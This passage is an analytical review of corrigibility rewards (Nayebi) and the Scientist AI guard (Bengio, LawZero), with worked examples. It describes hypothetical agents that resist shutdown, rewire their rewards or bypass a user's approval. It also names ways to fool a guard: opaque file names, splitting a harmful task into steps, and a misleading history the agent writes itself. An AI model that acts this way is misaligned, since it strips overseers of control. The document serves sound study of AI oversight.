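*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) tries to supply the incentives that Carey's module needs. Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) defined a corrigible agent as one that shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing its shutdown button, doesn't press the button itself, builds only sub-agents that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise does its task.

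Nayebi first argues that no single reward can guarantee all of this. The example is an agent that maximises one reward over time, in a world with three features. Switching off yields zero reward forever. Another action rewires the agent so that it receives a constant reward more than twice as large as any genuine one. The reward function also wrongly scores some catastrophic states as positive. The agent then resists shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than zero, rewires itself whenever it can, and goes through a catastrophe if something valuable lies beyond it.

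The proposed alternative has five components:

| Component | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, negative if that changes |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the assistant says is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | 0 if a set of other measures stays the same, negative if they change |
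| Task reward | The value of the result to the person, within fixed limits |

The assistant multiplies each score by a weight and maximises the total. The weights are far enough apart that a good task result can't make up for a loss of deference. Nayebi proves that, in a single round with exact scores and a perfect planner, the assistant always waits for approval, tells the truth and leaves the switch working, and that it does the task as well as it can within those limits.

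The total is still one number, so the rewiring argument would apply to it too. The theorem avoids this because its game has no action that changes the reward. The advantage of separate components is that designers reward deference directly, so deference no longer depends on what the assistant believes about the task.

### A weight gap with two components

The effect is easiest to see with only deference and task reward. Suppose deference has weight $w$ and the task reward ranges from −10 to +10. In the off-switch example, the assistant was certain an action was worth +10, and its user wrongly blocked good actions one time in five. The assistant bypassed her because acting had an expected reward of 10 and waiting had an expected reward of 8.

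With $w = 12$, acting scores −12 + 10 = −2 and waiting scores 12 + 8 = 20. Waiting would win even with the worst possible result, which scores 12 − 10 = 2. Waiting always leads by at least $2w - 20$, so deference dominates whenever $w$ is above 10.

Now suppose a network has learned the deference score and is wrong by $e$ in each direction, giving waiting $1-e$ and acting $-1+e$. The guaranteed lead becomes $2w(1-e) - 20$:

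| Deference weight | No error | Error of 0.1 | Error of 0.5 | Error of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 1.6 | −8 | −22.4 |
| 20 | 20 | 16 | 0 | −24 |
| 100 | 180 | 160 | 80 | −40 |

A negative number means the assistant may bypass the user. A heavier weight protects against moderate errors, but no weight helps once the error reaches 1, because the component then scores waiting and acting equally. Above 1, a heavier weight makes things worse, because the component rewards the assistant for acting without approval.

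Nayebi gives a general bound for learned components and an imperfect planner. In one round, the probability that the assistant acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right).$$

The $\Delta$s are the guaranteed leads for deference, truthfulness and low impact. $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the planner's shortfall from the best possible score, and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the weighted total. In the two-component example, with a weight of 100, an error of 0.05 and a perfect planner, the bound is 4 × 5/180, or about 11%. The direct calculation shows that this assistant would always wait, so the bound is conservative. Raising the weight further never brings the bound below 10%, because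 the weight multiplies the error as well as the lead.

### What the theorem needs

The paper's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorems require a limit on the largest error in any situation, which is much harder to establish. If a deference component is exact on 9,999 requests and has an error of 1.1 on one more, its mean-squared error is only about 0.0001, but the assistant could still bypass the user on that request. Testing a sample of requests can't rule this out.

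Longer tasks are harder still, because an assistant might accept a penalty for bypassing the user now in return for later rewards. For tasks with several steps, Nayebi's theorem requires each guaranteed lead to exceed anything the assistant could gain afterwards, which is possible only if later rewards count for very little. The paper gives an upper limit of one half for the discount factor $\gamma$, or one third for the low-impact component, but its conditions together require $\gamma$ to be below one ninth. The low-impact lead can't exceed that component's weight, $\alpha_4$, while the allowance for later gains is more than $8\alpha_4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, because the other three safety weights are all larger than $\alpha_4$. With $\gamma$ below one ninth, a reward two steps away would count for less than about 1.2% of an immediate one.

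Nayebi suggests capping rewards when the future matters more. However, a cap that applies equally to every step would also shrink the lead at the current step. With a discount factor of 0.05, extending the task from one step to five also multiplies the bound on failures by about 168,000, before counting the other changes in the formula. For now, we can conclude little from the theorem about an assistant that works for hours.

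A deferential assistant can also do harm if the person approves bad actions. In one of Nayebi's examples, an action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human always says yes, so the assistant asks and loses 2 every time. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that the person stops the assistant whenever she should expect the action to be worse than shutting down. However, this assistant keeps asking a user who has grown careless, whereas the one in the off-switch game would stop asking.

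Attackers could also overwrite the five values. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every modified agent, whether it will ever misbehave. The proof constructs an agent that misbehaves if and only if some other program finishes running, and no general method can predict whether a program will finish. For a limited number of steps, Nayebi proposes testing agents by simulation. In the proof for this limited case, the test passes an agent if its estimated chance of misbehaviour is below one quarter, so an agent that misbehaves in a tenth of runs could pass.

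Nayebi suggests ways to compute the five scores for language models, such as measuring deference by the probability of a stop token and truthfulness by checking statements against retrieved sources. The paper contains proofs but no experiments. Developers would also have to keep using the scores after training. If they trained a network to maximise the total and then deployed only that network, it would make decisions without using the readable scores, just as AssistanceZero acts without using its goal prediction once its search is off.

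### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving the assistant unchanged and checking its actions with a second system, called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available observations and gives each a probability. A separate inference network uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Scientist AI has no goals of its own, and as a guard it would block another system's action if the estimated risk was too high.

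As an example with made-up numbers, suppose an assistant is about to delete a folder. One theory, with a weight of 90%, is that the folder is a duplicate and deleting it has a 0.1% chance of doing serious harm. The other, with a weight of 10%, is that it is the only copy and the chance is 60%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 6.1%. A guard with a 1% limit would block the deletion, but would allow it if it considered only the more likely theory. An auditor could read both theories, because those in the world model have to be written in ordinary or formal language.

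The 2025 paper sets out two stages. In the short term, developers would fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate explanations and estimate worst-case risks. Later, they would train the inference network from scratch, partly on examples generated by the world model. The stronger safety claims depend on the second stage, because a fine-tuned model could keep behavior it learned from imitating people.

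*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for a later version, in which a predictor estimates the probability that statements are true. A second network, the Explainer, can propose explanations for the predictor to evaluate. Training follows two unusual rules.

The first rule concerns what counts as a fact. If a web page contains the claim that a folder is a duplicate, the training data records only that the claim appeared on the page. Whether the folder is a duplicate is an unobserved fact, so the predictor has to estimate its probability. Under the second rule, training never rewards a prediction for what happens after its release. This rules out some ordinary product development, including choosing between versions by measuring which one made fewer errors in use.

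The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. $C$ is the most that training can multiply this share. With invented values of one in a billion for $R$ and 1,000 for $C$, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. $R$ is plausibly small because serious harm would take many coordinated false reports of safety, which random errors rarely produce. $C$ is plausibly small too, because nothing in training directly rewards such coordination, but the theorem assumes a limit on $C$ instead of proving one.

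People have to trust the data, the starting probabilities, the code that applies the guard's limit, and the program that converts text into records of who said what. The predictor can learn everything else about the world, and the assistant it monitors can be any kind of network. The theorem covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not deliberate misuse, inputs designed to mislead, or mistakes caused by missing data.

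The guard limits the ratio between the odds of harm if an output goes ahead and the odds if the system withholds it. With a limit of three, it would block an output that raised a risk from one in a million to one in 100,000. It would allow one that raised a risk from 20% to 30%, because the odds increase by a factor of only 1.7. Developers would probably want an absolute limit as well.

### Objections to Scientist AI

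Most human writing consists of claims, so a predictor might learn only what people say and never learn to judge what is true. Bengio and colleagues reply that whenever someone claims X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations, so training also requires the predictor to judge whether X is true. They expect true facts to be useful because one fact can explain many separate claims, but they acknowledge that experiments would have to confirm this assumption.

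A harder objection is that the network might hold beliefs it never puts into words. Bengio and colleagues answer that the stated explanations feed into the prediction, so an explanation that only sounds good should lower accuracy and incur a penalty in training. But the predictor can also answer without the Explainer, and then the written explanation fails the dependence test of inspectability. They concede that a hidden process in the weights could still give coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety, but they rely on their rarity argument to claim that this is unlikely.

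Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, approves of guards that weigh several theories but argues that a neural network can't be one of those theories. He imagines a multiplication program that looks up each answer in an enormous table of unknown origin. Even if it passes 120 tests, nobody has a reason to trust its next answer, whereas a theory of how a pocket calculator works covers every pair of numbers. Worden regards a network's billions of weights as a table of this kind. He wants the guard's model of the world to use symbolic AI or conventional software, and to include people and society as well as physics.

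He is right that a proof about a simple program can cover cases nobody has tested. But he goes too far when he says that passing a test shows nothing beyond that test, since results from random tests can be used to bound how often a system fails on similar requests. His alternative would also require engineers to write down how people behave, which is where hand-written components have done worst. Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker assurance about the networks that training is likely to produce, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the finished network.

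### What exists in late 2026

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. LawZero has published the safety argument and a non-technical overview, and it also lists an experiment on whether existing language models can detect changes to their own internal activity. That experiment doesn't test the guard, which LawZero still says it expects to provide. The 2026 paper specifies what the program for converting text must do but gives no finished algorithm.

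BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments committed 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026, partly for computing infrastructure. In November, Be Giant reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. So the complete Scientist AI is still a proposal, with no published results on how well it detects harmful actions.

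### What a guard costs and what it can see

Carey's module would need almost no computation, but Nayebi's assistant would take up a lot of the user's time because it waits for approval before every action. At five seconds per approval, 1,000 actions a day would take 83 minutes. The user could approve whole categories in advance, such as any edit to one folder, but would then be approving actions without seeing them.

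A guard wouldn't need her approval, and it wouldn't change how the assistant works on the actions it allows. That makes it more attractive than forcing every decision through a readable bottleneck, which lowered accuracy in the concept-model experiments. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes accuracy and safety as reinforcing each other, but that claim is about the honesty of the predictor's answers, not how much compute it needs. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio thinks a guard must be at least as smart as the system it monitors, and would need training on the same scale as frontier models.

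Developers could limit the guard's running cost by using it only before the riskiest actions, as they could with explicit search. False alarms could be more annoying than the computing bill. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the guard wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, it will block about 100 harmless actions for every harmful one it could catch.

The guard can also check only what developers or the assistant give it. If an assistant asks to run a file called "cleanup" and the guard receives only that name, it can't tell that the file deletes the backups. Splitting a task into small steps causes a similar problem. Suppose each of 1,000 steps independently has a 0.1% chance of doing harm. Every step passes a 1% limit, but the chance that at least one does harm is 63%.

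LawZero plans for the guard to analyse a system's history as well as its current actions, which should help with tasks split into steps. But the assistant would write much of that history, and could use it to mislead the guard into approving a harmful action. The formal safety argument doesn't cover inputs designed to do this.
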